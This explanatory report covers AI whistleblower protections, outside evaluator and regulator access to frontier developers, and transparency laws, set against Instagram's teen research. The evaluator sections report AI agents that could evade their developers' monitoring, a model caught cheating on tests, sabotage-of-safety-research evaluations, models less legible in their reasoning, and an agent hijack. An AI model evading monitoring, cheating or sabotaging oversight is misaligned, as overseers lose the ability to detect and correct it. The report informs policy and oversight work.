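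## Can AI company employees safely report internal findings?

Haugen had left Facebook when the *Wall Street Journal* published its articles about her documents, so the company couldn't fire her, but it could have sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. An AI researcher who copied a similar set of studies in 2026 while still employed would risk being both fired and sued. The researcher's protection would depend on what the studies were about and who received them.

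### Haugen's legal position

Haugen's strongest protection came from her complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which her lawyers argued that Facebook had misled investors by making public claims that its own research contradicted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars employers from punishing people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover someone who complains only inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers complaints to a supervisor and reports to Congress, but it mainly applies to companies with publicly traded securities.

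Neither law does much to protect someone who goes to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing employees who had taken their concerns to a newspaper. Haugen was therefore much safer giving documents to the SEC than giving them to the *Journal*. Courts also tend to ask whether a whistleblower copied more than the complaint required, and copying tens of thousands of pages would be hard to justify.

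More AI developers now fall under both laws. Google and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes. OpenAI was still private that autumn. Its employees could report a securities violation to the SEC under Dodd-Frank, because private companies can defraud investors too. But they mostly lacked Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for internal complaints.

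Securities law protects investors, so it is of limited use for reporting safety findings. A researcher with alarming results from a user study or a model test would need reason to think the company had deceived its investors. If the company had said nothing on the subject, there might be no violation to report.

### Contracts and company policies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

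In July 2024, a complaint to the SEC by anonymous OpenAI employees became public, and five senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety work, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The employees objected to confidentiality agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. The complaint had a sound legal basis, because an SEC rule forbids anyone, including a private company, from impeding people who want to report to the Commission.

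A month earlier, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
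- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

The letter defined risk broadly, from manipulation to human extinction, so the definition could include research on users. But the letter had no legal force. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details about what their employers had done wrong. The confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more, but readers were still left without the kind of evidence Haugen had supplied.

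OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found the policy general, with few specific guarantees, and pointed out that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. In its October 2024 safety rules for dangerous models, it had already given staff an anonymous way to report breaches of those rules and promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

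A company can let staff report anything internally, including legal harms and worrying studies of users, so how it handles the reports matters more than what its policy covers. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what they do about them. OpenAI had not committed to this as of Transformer's article. Koch also said that an AI company he declined to name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

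In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), which cites the *Journal*. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with the warnings and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that retaliation is very hard to prove in a case like this.

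### What the laws protect

California already protects employees who report suspected violations of any law, either to the government or inside their company. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that a new law for AI workers would therefore be largely redundant unless it also covered dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who report a narrow set of dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (serious events that the law requires developers to report). They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and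 substantial danger arising from a *catastrophic risk*.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot's contribution to 500 suicides in a year would not count, because the deaths would be separate incidents and encouraging suicide is not on the list. The law thus covers some lawful conduct but almost no research on harm to users. As Transformer notes, it also defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed a year earlier.

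Sayidali and colleagues write that most other states protect only reports of illegal acts, and they name New York as the exception. But Bullock and Arnold also cite an Illinois law covering any "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, protecting them from retaliation starting in August 2026. The Directive covers contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, but usually only if earlier reports got no adequate response or the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets insiders contact the office anonymously.

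The Directive covers breaches of EU rules, including conduct that defeats their purpose, so it does not cover every lawful harm. But those rules include consumer and data protection law, and the AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm. A study of users is therefore more likely to qualify for protection in Europe than under SB 53. It is less clear how much the Directive would help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

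The broadest American proposal, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it that May. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI-related law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792* says they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor, and that those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

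The bill would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court. Meta has used such a clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company.

The bill's standard is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. This phrase comes from the law protecting federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Research on users could count as evidence of a danger to public health, and Legal 500 mentions chatbots that encourage delusions among the reasons for the bill. But a finding that heavy users are slightly lonelier probably wouldn't be serious enough.

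Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating the defence bill by early November because a vote to start had failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and have promised investigations that include AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee may therefore find more lawmakers willing to listen in 2027, even without a new law.

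### The October 2026 firings at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. None of them is known to have leaked an internal study or complained to a regulator, as Haugen did. Their case matters because they had argued for more safety work inside the company and two of them had worked with outsiders.

Their main concern was a model's *chain of thought*, the steps that many AI models write out before answering. Researchers read these steps to see why a model misbehaved, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In the summer of 2026, AI workers were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist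 at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article that carries the *Journal*'s account, says OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of the researchers had set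 their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that the company also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal,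 but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

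OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company did not object to the access itself, which makes it less clear what Wang had done wrong.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke, and it has published no evidence that any of them was the source of the leak. The company may have good reasons that it cannot share, since employers often keep such matters private and a detailed account might reveal the secret it was protecting. But it could presumably have given each researcher a written explanation, and all three say it didn't. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on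 29 October what the three had shared and why that justified firing them, with answers due by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of its staff. Their account is still plausible, because employees who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired have good reason to avoid all of them, even if OpenAI acted fairly. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, the three's letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". One of OpenAI's research leaders "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations in a staff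 memo.

SB 53 might protect part of what the researchers did. It could cover warning a superior that the company was losing its ability to monitor dangerous models, if they reasonably believed that this created a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But SB 53 does not list outside researchers among the people an employee may tell, so it would help much less with the conversations that OpenAI objected to.

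OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### Arguments for keeping protection narrow

AI companies have valuable secrets. A competitor that learned how a leading model works could save months of research. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, told its own employees not to share model designs with METR.

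Spies also want the internal information that employees might report, and to a security team, an employee who copies thousands of files for a regulator looks much like one who copies them for a foreign government. The leak investigation at OpenAI took place around the time a man was arrested on suspicion of bugging the company's meeting rooms. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal that would make large AI suppliers to the US military report on how they vet staff and guard against insider threats.

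Unrestricted disclosure could also discourage candour, a concern Facebook cited in 2021 when it withheld its research from senators. OpenAI likewise says it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". If any employee may publish a draft, companies will let fewer people see drafts, as Meta did after Haugen's leak. Employees can also be wrong about what a preliminary result means.

These are good arguments against a right to publish anything, but much weaker ones against a right to tell a regulator in confidence. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline for AI workers, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors and help officials act on what they learn. Federal law already gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress could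 extend this immunity to serious dangers that break no law.

The security argument is also weaker for studies of users, because they rarely contain anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. If Korbak is right about his former colleagues, firing people without a clear explanation discourages frank discussion too.

Deciding when employees should be free to go public is harder. A regulator may lack the staff or the will to act on a report, and the senators who wrote to Facebook in August 2021 did not get its research until the press had it. The EU generally protects public disclosure only after the authorities have failed to respond or when the danger is urgent, which seems a reasonable compromise. Under that rule, Haugen would have had a weaker claim to protection than many of her supporters might expect, because she was already giving documents to the *Journal* while her lawyers were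 preparing her complaints.

### Two employees with different findings

Suppose two researchers work in California for the same private frontier developer. One matched survey answers to conversation logs and found that teenagers who use its chatbot for more than two hours a day are twice as likely as other teenage users to develop thoughts of self-harm. The other tested the company's next model and found that it gives novices expert-level help with making a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. Both told their managers, who don't plan to change anything.

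| Route | Wellbeing study | Weapons evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general, under SB 53 | Not protected | Protected, if managing such risks is part of the tester's job |
| State attorney general, under California's general law | Protected if the researcher reasonably suspects a violation, such as deceiving customers | Protected on the same condition |
| SEC | Protected if the researcher reasonably suspects that the company misled investors | Protected on the same condition |
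| Congress, under the pending federal bill | Probably protected, if the danger is serious and specific enough | Very likely protected |
| Journalist | Little protection | Little protection, and the details could help an attacker |

The weapons tester has a fairly clear way to report the finding. It matches one of the dangers listed in SB 53, and the tester can take it to the attorney general without showing that the company broke the law. A contractor who ran the same test for an outside firm would not be protected, because SB 53 covers only the developer's employees.

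The wellbeing researcher first has to find a legal violation. If the company has told parents that it knows of no link between heavy use and self-harm, the study is evidence that it deceived them, and the researcher can report this to the attorney general under California's general law. The same study may show only a lawful harm if the company has said nothing on the subject. A cautious company can therefore reduce what its staff can report by making fewer public claims about its users.

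The wellbeing study, whose findings most resemble those Haugen disclosed, would be much safer to publish than the weapons evaluation. But the laws in force in late 2026 give the wellbeing researcher less protection than the weapons researcher.

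## What can regulators and outside evaluators see?

The public depends less on whistleblowers when outsiders can already see a company's records. The access that regulators and outside evaluators have to AI developers ranges from reading public documents to working in the developer's office. Developers grant the deepest access voluntarily. Agencies with legal powers can compel answers, but they work mainly from what the company sends them.

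| Access | Who has it | By what right | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Everyone | The developer's choice and some legal duties | The developer |
| An account on a released model | Anyone who signs up | The developer's terms of use | The tester |
| A model before release | British and American government testers, METR and a few others | Voluntary agreements | Varies, and the developer may have to approve |
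| Internal records | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission, some evaluators | Law for the agencies, contracts for the evaluators | The agency, within confidentiality rules, or the evaluator, after redactions |
| A desk inside the company | METR at Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research briefly at OpenAI | Contracts | The evaluator, after redactions |

### Testing the model

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have only tested models over the internet. Such tests can show what a model does, but not whether the developer's staff monitor it properly. Anyone with an account can run them on a released model and publish the results, although the developer could suspend the account. Some researchers want developers to promise not to suspend the accounts of people who test in good faith.

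Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes some of the results. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that, combined with a trick that hijacks the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. The partnerships also included tests of safeguards against biological misuse.

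This work was useful, but the public heard about it from OpenAI, roughly two months after CAISI's tests. The British institute also publishes under its own name. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. Readers can examine the institute's methods there without relying on a developer's summary.

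In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the models. Because the process would be classified, the public may never see the test results.

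The review is voluntary, but the government can put heavy pressure on a company that refuses a request. About two weeks after the order, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two models because one model's safeguards could be bypassed. When Anthropic refused, the administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic removed public access to both models worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The government showed that it could keep a model off the market, but outsiders gained no new right to see the evidence.

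METR also tests models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same way. So a developer with a right of approval may allow unfavorable findings to be published, though readers can't know what METR would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

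### Records that agencies can demand

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their chatbots. According to The American Prospect, the FTC asked how they make money from engagement, handle what users type, share data and monitor their products for negative effects. The FTC can require these answers without first accusing a company of breaking the law. It decides whether to publish a report on the answers, and any report must leave out trade secrets.

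A month after the orders, Character Technologies said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was also facing lawsuits over deaths, so it is unclear how much the orders influenced that decision. The FTC did not send the orders to Anthropic, but it has since opened a wider probe of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed the probe to Reuters in late September 2026.

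The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that breaks the rules. An evaluation can extend to the source code, which is much deeper access than a test account provides. But the Act requires officials to protect confidential material, so normally only the Commission sees the answer to an information request, and the public might learn little from it.

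The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code doesn't give these evaluators a general right to read the company's research.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor of their choice every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the state's frontier AI law, whose requirements include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, but a company that promised very little might pass easily.

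These audits may never begin, because a draft federal bill released in June would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Lau and colleagues list the Illinois law among the laws that would be suspended. The bill would itself require audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, and agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave the METR researchers this access about two weeks later, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised in an essay on 12 September to host outside evaluators. The accord therefore deserves little credit for METR's access, which is the clearest example so far of the independent evaluation that the companies agreed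 to.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research began piloting this arrangement at OpenAI. One researcher from each organisation studied the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misaligned behaviour.

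The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wanted to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether an agent could evade the monitoring, CNA reported. By 11 August they had found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions.

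OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to those terms, which also let OpenAI remove sensitive details from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups were not free to reveal any removals, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI took out anything important.

OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, and the summary appeared at least three months later.

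The evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring (UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*). It seems to have worked well as a way to find security problems, since two people found several in three weeks and the company could start fixing them. It did much less to help outsiders decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was now good enough.

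METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a separate job with different terms. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators spent six days on site instead of the planned two because OpenAI agreed to extra visits. The evaluators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work and its terms, but in this case the published report discussed how much the redactions mattered.

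### Six evaluators at Anthropic

METR first worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of internal agents. METR found flaws, and Anthropic fixed one of them less than 24 hours later. Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out most of the terms.

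| | OpenAI pilot | Anthropic arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Length | Three weeks | Ongoing |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Redactions | Sensitive information, with no independent disclosure of what OpenAI removed | Narrow categories agreed in advance, which METR can publicly dispute |

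Anthropic staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models are off limits.

The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR proposed private interviews with developers' staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Private interviews may be especially hard to arrange at OpenAI, which had just fired its main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised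 evaluators access similar to an employee's.

So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish. Strict control is easier to justify for that subject than for most others. Evaluators in a middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

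A METR report published on 5 November shows that a developer can remove much of an outside evaluator's evidence without vetoing anything. METR spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

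Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the new embedded arrangement, so it doesn't test those terms directly. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he admitted, "We redacted a lot." He thought explaining exactly what had sped up the research would have helped competitors go faster and made the risks worse.

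That is a plausible reason, and Anthropic did let METR publish an awkward conclusion less than two months after Amodei had urged the industry to slow down. But METR also said, with little confidence, that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check that analysis and have to rely on METR's judgment, although METR could at least tell them that evidence was missing.

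### From silence to a full report

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system misses 30 of 100 test attacks:

- **No information.** The public doesn't learn that the evaluation took place.
- **A statement that it happened.** The public learns who visited the company, when and why. People may take this as a sign that the company passed.
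- **A summary report.** The public learns that the system missed a substantial share of attacks, what the evaluators recommended and what limited their work.
- **A detailed report.** The public also learns about the 30 misses, how the evaluators designed the attacks and which parts of the system they couldn't test.

A contract can also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings after seeing them. The public would then get only a statement of the evaluation's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would probably use it to block bad findings. Outsiders should be suspicious when an evaluation ends with only that statement, just as buyers in the economists' example should be suspicious of a seller who is known to have a test result but doesn't share it.

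The OpenAI pilot produced a summary. METR's November report was detailed, but so much evidence had been removed that readers could check only part of it. A report's length is therefore a poor guide to how open it is.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could redact narrow kinds of sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Developers would publish their response to each important recommendation. Serious problems they failed to fix would go to their boards and, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

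A company can refuse access. Developers will give more access if they control more of what is disclosed, and an evaluator that insists on full independence may not get any. An evaluator that wants to return next year also has a reason to be gentle. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free computing credit for using them. Experts have also raised concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

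Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the kind of access METR has, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Some senior American examiners also have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule or rotate between companies, but few people have the necessary expertise, so either would make it harder to find staff.

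An evaluator's records can also end up in court, as happened when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary evaluations could expose well-meaning companies to legal risk while protecting those that refuse to be evaluated.

### Access to research on users

Embedded evaluators look mainly for dangers from the models themselves. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might come across a study of lonely users, but isn't there to look for one and couldn't check it against customers' conversations. If lawyers had been closely involved in the study, the company might claim that parts of it were privileged, as Meta did with documents about its teen research.

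Anthropic has given outsiders some access to usage data through a different programme. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) says it could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say over the findings. The contracts allow the teams to publish results that are inconvenient for the company.

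The Oxford team is studying how people feel while using Claude, which makes its work the closest of the three to the Instagram research. In its early results, people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. This doesn't show that the warmth improved their mood, because cheerful people may also get warmer replies.

A sample of 250,000 conversations could help researchers study fairly rare problems. Anthropic's earlier research found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 190 in a sample this size. But the outside teams could not read any of the conversations. Claude sorted them into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. They practised on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

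The studies also used separate samples of conversations from April and May, so they were poorly suited to tracking whether someone became lonelier over several months. Anthropic included only its free and individual paid plans. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run and hasn't decided whether it can expand the work.

Even a larger version of this programme would not give outsiders access to Anthropic's unpublished studies. It lets them ask questions that the company may have neglected, which helps when nobody has looked for a harm, but not much when the company has found one and kept quiet.

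The FTC's orders come closer to the research that Facebook kept private, because they require companies to explain how they monitor their products for harm. The orders also have legal force, unlike the letter that two senators sent to Facebook in August 2021. But a company could describe its surveys and classifiers without volunteering every unfavourable result, so the FTC might need to ask for the studies themselves. The European Commission could also request such studies if it needed them to check compliance with the AI Act. Whether it would need them depends on which harms the Act covers. Through either route, officials could learn about a study like Instagram's years before the public did.

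## Would AI transparency laws have forced out Instagram's teen research?

An agency that demands a company's records usually has to know what to ask for. Transparency laws require companies to publish or report certain information without being asked. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. None of these laws would have made Facebook release its research on teenagers. The three American laws wouldn't make an AI company release similar research about a chatbot either, though some of it might reach officials under the European law.

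### The test

Whether a law would force out a study depends on six questions:

- Does the law cover the company?
- Does it cover the harm?
- Must the company disclose the research finding, or only a summary?
- Who receives the disclosure?
- What can the company remove from it?
- When is it due?

The answer can differ between social media and AI, so it helps to test two cases. The first is Instagram's teen research as it stood in 2021, if today's laws had already been in force. In the second, a frontier developer surveys teenage users of its chatbot and gets the same result, with about a third of the girls who already have a body image problem saying the chatbot makes it worse.

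### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2021, Facebook had enough revenue but hadn't trained a model that large. GPT-3, the best-known AI model of the time, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/300 of the threshold. Facebook would have been exempt regardless of what its researchers found. The large frontier developer in the second run would be covered.

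The harm is a bigger obstacle. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 must involve "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
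- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy this definition almost word for word.

The harm described in the teen research falls far short of the legal threshold. Feeling worse about one's body is not usually a serious injury, it happens to each girl separately, and the model does none of the three things on the list.

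A lawyer might have more success with a case about a faulty update. If an update like OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o led more than 50 users to hurt themselves, a court might treat its release as a single incident. But the lawyer would also have to show that the model had committed something like assault or had evaded control, and flattering a vulnerable person is hard to describe as either.

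SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it and whether the company follows its own safety framework. Zuckerberg's incomplete answer to Congress in March 2021 would not have broken this rule even if he had been talking about a chatbot. The states now suing OpenAI over what it said about ChatGPT's safety are doing so under consumer protection law.

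In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators noted that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and wrote that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier AI can do. That comes close to describing the problem in the Facebook Papers, but the law's duties are limited to catastrophic risk.

### What a summary can leave out

If the state laws covered harm to teenagers' mental health, a large developer would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results whenever it released a new or substantially modified model. It could put them in a system card. But this requirement covers only assessments done under the developer's own published safety framework, so a study by another team for other reasons might not count. If a survey was finished after a model's release, the developer could also wait until the next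 release to publish a summary.

An accurate summary can still hide the result that matters. Facebook could have summarised its most famous finding by writing that two-thirds of teenage girls with a body image problem said Instagram helped or made no difference. A reader who saw only that sentence would probably have been reassured.

Normally every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so journalists can't get them through a records request.

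All three states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Embarrassment isn't a valid reason, but a company might call an embarrassing study a trade secret. Facebook told senators in 2021 that its research was proprietary.

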